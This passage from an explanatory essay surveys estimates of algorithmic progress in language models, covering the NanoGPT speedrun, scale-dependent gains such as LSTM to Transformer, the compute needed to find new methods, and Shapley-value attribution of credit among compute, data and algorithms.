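In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out another weakness of this formula: it assumes that every developer has equally good methods at a given date. One of his own papers made the same assumption, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping it could substantially raise or lower the estimated growth rate, and might make it as much as nine times slower.

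Extending the trend over many years adds to the risk of error. From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, but no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so with the implied gain, effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. It lowers the reducible part of the loss by only 4.6%, but they translate this into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

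### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun offers a more controlled measurement. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The loss is measured on held-out text from FineWeb, a web dataset. The model can use only about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year. Some of that speedup came from catching up, because the starting recipe was behind the research of its day. By METR's breakdown, ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas contributed 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed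 1.6.

Hans Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over a longer period in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He treats the starting recipe as representative of the methods used for GPT-2 in 2019, so a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years to 2026 averages out to a factor of about 1.6 per year.

A faster training run doesn't necessarily use fewer FLOP. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, which cut the time by 2.4%. Gundlach used AI coding tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Improvements like the PyTorch update made training only about 1.1 times faster in total.

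The rate of 1.6 times a year matches an earlier result from Gundlach's group, whose experiments imply 1.58 times a year from 2012 to 2023 for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. The match is partly a coincidence, because for 2019 to 2023, the only years both estimates cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on small models or in this contest, and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

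The latest record, from October 28, 2026, is 6.702 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) describes how he cut the time from 39.9 seconds. The computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, use 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

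Brunborg gives examples from the test text, including passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these examples, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record model. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

This record is harder to interpret than earlier ones. The table gives the model access to far more text than the network trains on, so the contest no longer measures only how well a method learns from fixed data. The 6ND estimate of compute also leaves out the lookup. Spreading the full 400-fold speedup over seven years would raise the annual rate of improvement from a factor of 1.6 to about 2.4, and a single entry would account for most of the increase. It is unknown whether large models would benefit as much, since they can memorise more rare passages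 without the table.

### Why the annual rates differ

The highest recent estimates come from comparing finished models, including their post-training. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an aggregate benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

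The analyst first chooses a score, then finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. If the compute fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, for example, the gain would be tenfold. Repeating this for many scores gives a median gain of 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights set by the analyst's judgement, is about 60-fold a year.

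| Estimate | Gain per year | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Photographs and target accuracy |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | Dataset, model size and target loss |
| Gundlach, with better data added | 2.2 | Model size and target performance |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | About 3 | Test text and target loss, with pretraining only |
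| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Benchmark score only |

Most of the differences follow from the last column. Gundlach's estimate rises from 1.6 to 2.2 when it includes a tenfold gain from data, which raises the total gain from 30-fold to 300-fold. The tenfold figure comes from a replication by Karpathy, who matched GPT-2 Small on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 10 billion tokens. Gundlach assumes that the original was trained on about 100 billion, counting repeats.

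Better text explains only part of the tenfold gain; Gundlach thinks it accounts for a factor of 2 to 4. GPT-2's training also repeated the same text many times, perhaps ten or more, and probably used a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach notes, too, that the newer dataset, FineWeb-Edu, may resemble the HellaSwag benchmark more closely.

In the estimate of about 3, model size and data both vary. The estimate also includes the change from older architectures to the transformer, and any gain that grows with compute counts as progress over time.

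The step up to 16 or 60 has several causes. Post-training improved rapidly in these years, and its gains show up in benchmark scores but not in pretraining loss. Developers can also target a benchmark more easily than the loss on broad text. Finally, this estimate measures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to reach a level that another model has already reached. A later developer can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's answers, and the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

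A catch-up rate of 60 therefore does not mean the leading developer's effective compute grows 60-fold a year on top of its physical growth. The estimate is also noisy. Ho warns that lines fitted to a handful of models sometimes give absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. MIRI itself expects a catch-up rate of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Estimates with similar values can measure different things. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three well-known figures of about 3 to 4 times a year. Two are an estimate by Ho and colleagues and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, and Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects small models trained to imitate ever-better large ones.

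### What counts as an algorithm's gain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who stresses that he has never trained a language model, counts only changes to the learning algorithm. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction of its settings, these changes have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year. He estimates a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes combined. He adds another factor of 2 for improvements that nobody has measured carefully.

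Byrnes puts engineering improvements in a separate category because they have a ceiling. A chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Treating these improvements as algorithmic progress can also double-count gains. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the share drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times as fast. But an analyst who assumes 60% use when calculating the growth in compute has already included that speedup.

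Amodei guesses that algorithmic efficiency grows about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects the figure includes some such double counting. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 16,000-fold in seven years. But Amodei offered the figure only for the present and said progress had probably sped up. Byrnes also has no access to Anthropic's internal measurements, so his explanation is speculative.

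The effect of the definition is easiest to see in a single case. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, matched GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks in 2026 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this rough division:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data)

Over seven years, the whole reduction averages a factor of 2.5 a year. The rate is 1.9 without hardware and 1.3 for learning algorithms alone. The individual factors are guesses, but any similar division would produce a wide range of rates from the same two models.

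In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho uses a much broader definition, which includes data and post-training. He finds that published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1 to 300 times. His own best guess is about 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that scores much higher on MMLU after about the same amount of training compute. A calculation based on OpenAI's models gives a yearly gain of 2 to 5 times, but it uses only one benchmark and leaves out reasoning models.

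Ho's guess of 10 times a year and Byrnes's 1.3 are compatible in principle, since most of what Ho counts is outside Byrnes's category. But Ho finds his own figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10 times a year implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency, and their architectures are not different enough to account for it. He thinks the gain comes partly from better data and partly from a few algorithmic changes that save more as compute grows.

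## Why an algorithm's value depends on compute

If a few methods save a larger share of compute as budgets grow, as Ho suspects, then their compute-equivalent gain depends on the budget used to measure it. A developer can then increase the gain by buying more chips, without inventing a new method.

### Constant gains and growing gains

When a developer chooses model size and data well at every budget, loss tends to follow a power law in compute:

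L(C) = E + Q/C^s

Q sets the level of the reducible loss, and s sets how fast it falls as compute grows. The Hoffmann formula implies exactly this form at the best split, with s equal to about 0.15. Suppose an old and a new method have different values of Q and s but the same irreducible loss. Their compute-equivalent gain, g, then satisfies

Q_old/(g × C)^s_old = Q_new/C^s_new

Solving for g gives

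g(C) = (Q_old/Q_new)^(1/s_old) × C^(s_new/s_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every budget. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the two methods form parallel lines. If the new method has the larger exponent, the lines spread apart and the gain is scale-dependent. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, g grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times the compute makes the gain ten times larger.

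*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores to model capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, with slope k and intercept b. A method that raises b reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability by the same factor at every compute budget, while one that raises k reduces it by a larger factor at larger budgets. The paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that only b changes.

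### Removing new methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for both kinds of gain in the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's group estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
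| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but when the researchers compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one part from a system whose parts were designed to work together makes that part look more valuable than it was.

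The size of the overlap is uncertain. The separate gains from four changes made since the first Transformer multiply to 3.55, but the measured joint gain is 1.33. That joint figure comes from lines fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs give a joint gain of 2.7, which implies much less overlap.

Either way, small models don't account for the historical estimate. Multiplying 7.9 by rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts models (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives about 76, and the historical estimate is 290 times larger.

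### From the LSTM to the Transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text to see how the performance gap between them changes with scale. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture.

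The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gap grew because the LSTM needed a larger proportional increase in compute for the same improvement. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, going from 5.3 to 4.4 means cutting the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5. By the fitted exponents, that takes about 27 times the compute with a Transformer and about 98 times with an LSTM.

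With these exponents, the gain in the formula above grows as C^0.39, so a tenfold larger budget multiplies it by about 2.4. A developer who buys ten times as many chips therefore gets about 24 times as much effective compute, measured in LSTM terms. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77.

The later changes made little difference to the exponent. A Transformer with four components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, and training with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW also had little effect. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as scale-invariant. That is a reasonable simplification, but if the exponents are taken literally, even the step from 0.089 to 0.093 would roughly double the gain between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

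### A gain that appears only at scale

The move from Kaplan's rule for splitting compute to Hoffmann's is a scale-dependent gain of another kind, because the architecture stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it by assuming that Hoffmann's published formula is correct. For each budget C, they worked out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, then the compute that a model with the best split would need to reach the same loss. The ratio is

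M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in the brackets are the size term and the data term under Kaplan's rule. The data term shrinks slowly, as C^−0.0756, because Kaplan's rule adds little text as compute budgets grow. At large scale the data term dominates, and M grows roughly as the square root of compute.

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain from reallocation |
|---|---|
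| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^25 | 46 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend almost the same model, so there is nothing to gain.

The table probably overstates the historical gain, because developers did not follow Kaplan's rule closely. The formula gives a gain of about 13 for Gopher's training run, but that figure is for a model with about 720 billion parameters, and DeepMind gave Gopher 280 billion. At Gopher's actual size, the gain is about 4. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe developers used for many models.

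### The total at 2023 budgets

Putting the pieces together for a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (reallocation) × 2.6 (scale-invariant changes) ≈ 3,360

The gains multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which add. The combined gain is a factor of 3,360, whose natural logarithm is 8.12. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 7.18 of that, or 88%, and the Transformer alone contributes 72%.

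On this account, algorithmic progress has varied widely with compute budget. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for the same period. A university group training small models would have gained far less from the same decade of published research than a company training large ones.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

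By the 6ND rule, the largest runs in these experiments used 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger, so the estimated total efficiency gain depends on how far the two scaling trends diverge when extrapolated to that budget. Changing the difference between their exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives estimates from 485 to 35,860.

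The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave 6,930 for the same period, about twice the later figure. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes has varied less. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, put it at 91% for a 2025 budget. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that most of the reconstructed gain depends on scale than for any particular total.

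Writing for Epoch AI, Ho worries that the way an algorithm's value depends on scale might itself change with scale. Two algorithms whose scaling curves diverge for small models could have parallel curves for large ones, and no experiment on small models can rule this out.

Poor tuning could also have exaggerated the difference. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A single setting can matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the best loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They did test two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse than one-layer ones at every size they tried. Still, better tuning of large LSTMs would narrow the gap between the exponents.

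Earlier studies disagree about whether a better architecture can change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little change across architectures, and in much of the theory, the exponent is a property of the data. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs at modelling speech, and the exponents of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular networks also depended on the architecture. Most small changes to an architecture probably don't affect the exponent, while a few large ones can.

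The reconstructed 3,360-fold gain also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data could plausibly explain much of that gap, since the experiments used the same dataset throughout and Patel and Han attribute a 12-fold gain to datasets between 2019 and 2025. But Gundlach and colleagues note that Whitfill's objection to the historical fit could cut the 22,000-fold estimate about tenfold, which would put it below their own total and eliminate the gap.

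Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant gain of 2 times, but that gain may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies that found larger gains that grow with compute, one of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ considerably, but if the gain does grow with compute, the scale-dependent share is higher than 88%. Mohri's experiments suggest that other gains, such as those from some data filters, shrink with scale.

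### A second attempt to sort the methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones, mostly using published results. Their figures for the Transformer come from the paper that introduced it. On English-to-French translation, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as the best earlier model, which took 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold reduction. A larger Transformer performed about as well as a group of older networks that used roughly 50 times as much compute.

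They therefore estimate the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times and that of mixture-of-experts models at 7 to 11 times. They class rotary position encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent and estimate each one's gain at about 1.7 times. These estimates fit the pattern that the largest gains come from methods that need scale. But they classified some methods by argument instead of measurement. For instance, they call sparse attention compute-dependent because its main benefit is handling very long texts, which usually takes a lot of compute.

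Their experiments give the classification only partial support. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Two methods they class as compute-dependent had higher gains in the larger model, with multi-query attention rising from 0.67 to 0.93 and sparse attention from 0.52 to 0.96. A gain below 1 means the method wastes compute, so both went from harmful to roughly neutral.

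The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods changed just as much. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of running the same calculation) together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. A compute-independent gain should not fall by half when the model roughly doubles in size. The short training may partly explain the drop, since the full-size model takes about 600,000 steps to converge.

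The results for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with each other. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542, so its gain should be above 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, not 0.96. Their survey of published results is more informative than the results from these two model sizes.

### Progress compared with what?

Scale-dependence makes it hard to state a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a larger budget and never changes its methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models would grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would not grow relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token. The gain over dense Transformers would stay at a factor of 2.

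The 63% growth comes entirely from larger compute budgets. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which, with the fitted exponents, raises the advantage over LSTMs by 60 to 70% a year. The company's advantage over a rival still using LSTMs would therefore grow each year without the company learning anything new about training models.

If compute budgets rise steadily, fitting progress by date, as Ho's group did, can therefore make one old invention look like a series of new ones. Measurements at a fixed small scale avoid this problem, which is one reason they tend to show slower progress.

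Forethought used figures from the first version of the paper to show how much compute growth affects efficiency gains. With compute budgets growing as they did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the introduction of the Transformer. The paper's revised exponents would change both numbers, but any positive difference between the exponents makes the gain larger when budgets grow.

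Past rates of progress are also a limited guide to the future because they depend on the reference algorithm. A company that compared its methods with the LSTM could keep measuring rapid progress as long as its compute budget grew, even if its best method stayed the same.

### Finding algorithms takes compute

Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to train models to learn whether an idea works. Most of a leading company's research compute may go into such trials. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training runs of its products. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies.

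Individual inventions have often needed much less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. Training all the models in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/14,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla, and was done on a single machine with eight chips.

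Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a large model to check the result. Developing them may still require a lot of hardware. Barnett gives the example of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, whose developers used the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s.

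Among the other innovations, the compute behind each paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computation per dollar improved only roughly 1.3-fold a year, so research groups were also spending more. Even so, a group limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could have developed about half of the innovations.

These figures count only published experiments, leaving out failed ideas, early trials and later tests at larger scale. Researchers therefore used at least this much compute, but a group with a smaller budget might have needed less if it had planned its experiments more carefully. Barnett also had to leave out innovations that companies keep secret, which may have taken the most compute to develop.

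Barnett's totals are small, yet OpenAI devotes a large share of its compute to experiments, which suggests that testing ideas at scale takes far more compute than coming up with them. This testing is necessary because a small experiment can't reveal a gain that is absent at its scale, as with the reallocation at 10^19 FLOP, and it can make a method look good that fails at larger scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

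Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by one of Sanderson's co-authors, goes further and concludes that the largest advances historically needed large amounts of compute to develop as well as to validate. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is evidence against the claim about development, because the Transformer's inventors found a more than 20-fold saving with modest compute. Experiments with more compute later showed that the benefit was even larger.

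More compute can also make a good idea easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. With today's compute budgets, even a badly built Transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM, because the flaws would remove only part of a very large advantage. With a small compute budget, the advantage would be smaller, so a careless test could hide it completely.

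### Can researchers take the place of experiments?

Algorithmic progress would depend less on compute if companies could make up for a shortage of it by hiring more or better researchers, who would choose their experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its research effort the same at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning one can largely replace the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning a shortage of either holds back research.

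Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their formula for research effort F, with research compute K and labour H, is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. If companies minimize their costs, this implies a relationship that a regression can estimate:

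ln(K/H) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies raised compute per employee more than proportionally in response.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models instead of just a quantity of compute. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

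The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a full-scale experiment, which rose. If compute becomes 10 times cheaper while a leading training run grows 100-fold, an experiment at full scale costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. That looks like replacing researchers with compute if compute was getting cheaper, but like paying for something researchers could not replace if experiments were getting more expensive.

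The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies research compute was nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio would. It would distort the second version most, where a constant ratio means that the number of full-scale experiments stayed the same for a decade. Assuming a constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which probably helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation.

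How fast algorithms can improve on a fixed supply of compute depends heavily on σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83, so the inputs are mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would then speed up algorithmic progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula gives a limit of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), or 32. The limit is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 512 for σ = 0.9, and there is no limit when σ is 1 or more. Estimates of σ run from −0.10 to 2.58, so we can infer almost nothing from them about how tight the constraint is.

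Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assumed the middle case, σ = 1, in which each input's influence equals its share of spending. They put compute's share at about two thirds, so doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, while doubling compute raises it by 59%. This is a convenient benchmark, but it assumes a value for σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

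In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive and said it was still unclear whether larger training runs require more experimental compute. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams and measure each team's progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose replacing some of the human labour with AI systems, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

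Ho and Whitfill also called for randomized compute budgets and for tests of how well methods found in small training runs carry over to large ones. They note that testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading company's full training run, so only a few organisations could do it.

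## Can the credit be divided among the inputs?

A scale-dependent gain requires both the method and a large budget, so it cannot clearly be credited to either. Studies of AI progress still assign percentages of the credit to compute, data and algorithms. Those percentages depend partly on how neural networks behave and partly on the choice of accounting method.

### Several ways to share one gain

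Suppose more compute alone raises a model's score by 4 points, a better algorithm alone raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 10. An analyst who adds compute first credits it with 4 points and the algorithm with the remaining 6. An analyst who adds the algorithm first credits it with 1 point and compute with the remaining 9. Compute's share of the gain is therefore 40% or 90%, depending on the order in which the two are added.

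Further experiments can't settle this because the analyst already has every possible measurement, namely the score with neither change, with each alone and with both. The two accounts differ over the 5 points (10 − 4 − 1) that appear only when both changes are present. These points are the interaction, and each account credits all of them to the input it adds last.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings, averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. Compute gets (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 points and the algorithm gets (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, so each gets what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. With three inputs, there are six orders to average over.

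Under this rule, the shares always add up to the total, two inputs with identical effects get equal shares, and an input that never changes the score gets nothing. It is the only rule that does all this and also stays consistent when the analyst adds the scores of two tests together. But these are requirements for a fair division, and meeting them doesn't show what caused the gain. No fact about neural networks requires giving compute half of the interaction. Giving compute 80% of the interaction, for a total of 8 points, would fit the same scores.

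The result also depends on how the analyst lists the inputs. If the analyst splits compute into chips and electricity, each useless without the other, the algorithm's share falls from 3.5 points to 2.7, although no score has changed.

### When the shares are unambiguous

The problem disappears if each effect is a constant multiplier and the analyst measures both on a log scale. In the earlier example, tenfold growth in physical compute and a constant threefold gain from better methods made effective compute grow 30-fold. In ordinary units the order still matters, because compute adds 9 units if it grows first (1 to 10 to 30) but 27 if the methods improve first (1 to 3 to 30). On a log scale, compute contributes ln 10 = 2.30 and the methods ln 3 = 1.10 in either order, so compute's share is 68%.

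*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates historical gains of a millionfold from physical compute and 22,000-fold from algorithms. Dividing the credit in proportion to the logarithms of these gains gives compute a share of 58%.

The order in which the inputs are added matters again if an algorithm's gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is compute. Suppose this gain is 8-fold at the starting budget and compute then grows 100-fold. The gain rises to about 48-fold, so effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, grows about 4,800-fold. An analyst who adds compute first credits it with a factor of 100, or 54% of the logarithm of the total increase. An analyst who adds the Transformer first credits compute with a factor of about 600, or 75%.

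Dividing the credit is even harder when data is limited. Suppose a developer with 0.1 trillion tokens enlarges a model from 10 to 100 billion parameters and adopts a method that makes each token as useful as four. By the refitted Hoffmann constants, the method is equivalent to about 7 times the compute for the smaller model. For the larger model, the equivalent is infinite and can't be expressed as a percentage, because the new loss of 2.008 is below 2.015, the lowest loss the old method could approach on this data with a model of any size.

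Measured in loss, though, the same two changes add up neatly. The larger model lowers the loss by 0.088 and the method lowers it by 0.079, whichever comes first, because one shrinks the size term and the other shrinks the data term. So whether two inputs interact depends on the yardstick as well as on the inputs. (If the size and data terms don't simply add, as the Meta study found, the interaction returns here too.)

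### The division for image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the Shapley value to models that classify ImageNet photographs. They first fitted a formula to the published results of about a hundred models:

accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Each quantity in brackets grows with the logarithm of the physical input and with the year of publication, which stands in for better algorithms. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a severe shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute there is. They then used the formula to estimate how much each input contributed to the improvement between pairs of well-known models.

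| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | No growth |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. That is close to the split for the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large Transformer for images. For other pairs of models, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, as in the step from AlexNet to ResNet50, and scaling mattered more later, as in the step from ResNet50 to ViT-e.

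The choice of performance measure has little effect on the shares. When Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit again using the log-odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy, the shares changed by less than 3 percentage points.

### The divisions for language models

For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. It again uses the Shapley value, applied here to reductions in perplexity between twelve pairs of models. The table gives five of these pairs, with the revised figures from the conference version. The RNN (recurrent neural network) is an older design, and the LSTM is an improved form of it.

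| From | To | Model size | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Algorithms get only 18% of the credit for the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, even though it includes the most important change of architecture in the period. In the fitted formula, algorithmic progress depends only on the publication date, so the 18% represents two years of average progress, regardless of what anyone invented in those years. Ho and colleagues call the shares illustrative because they rest on single best estimates with no allowance for uncertainty.

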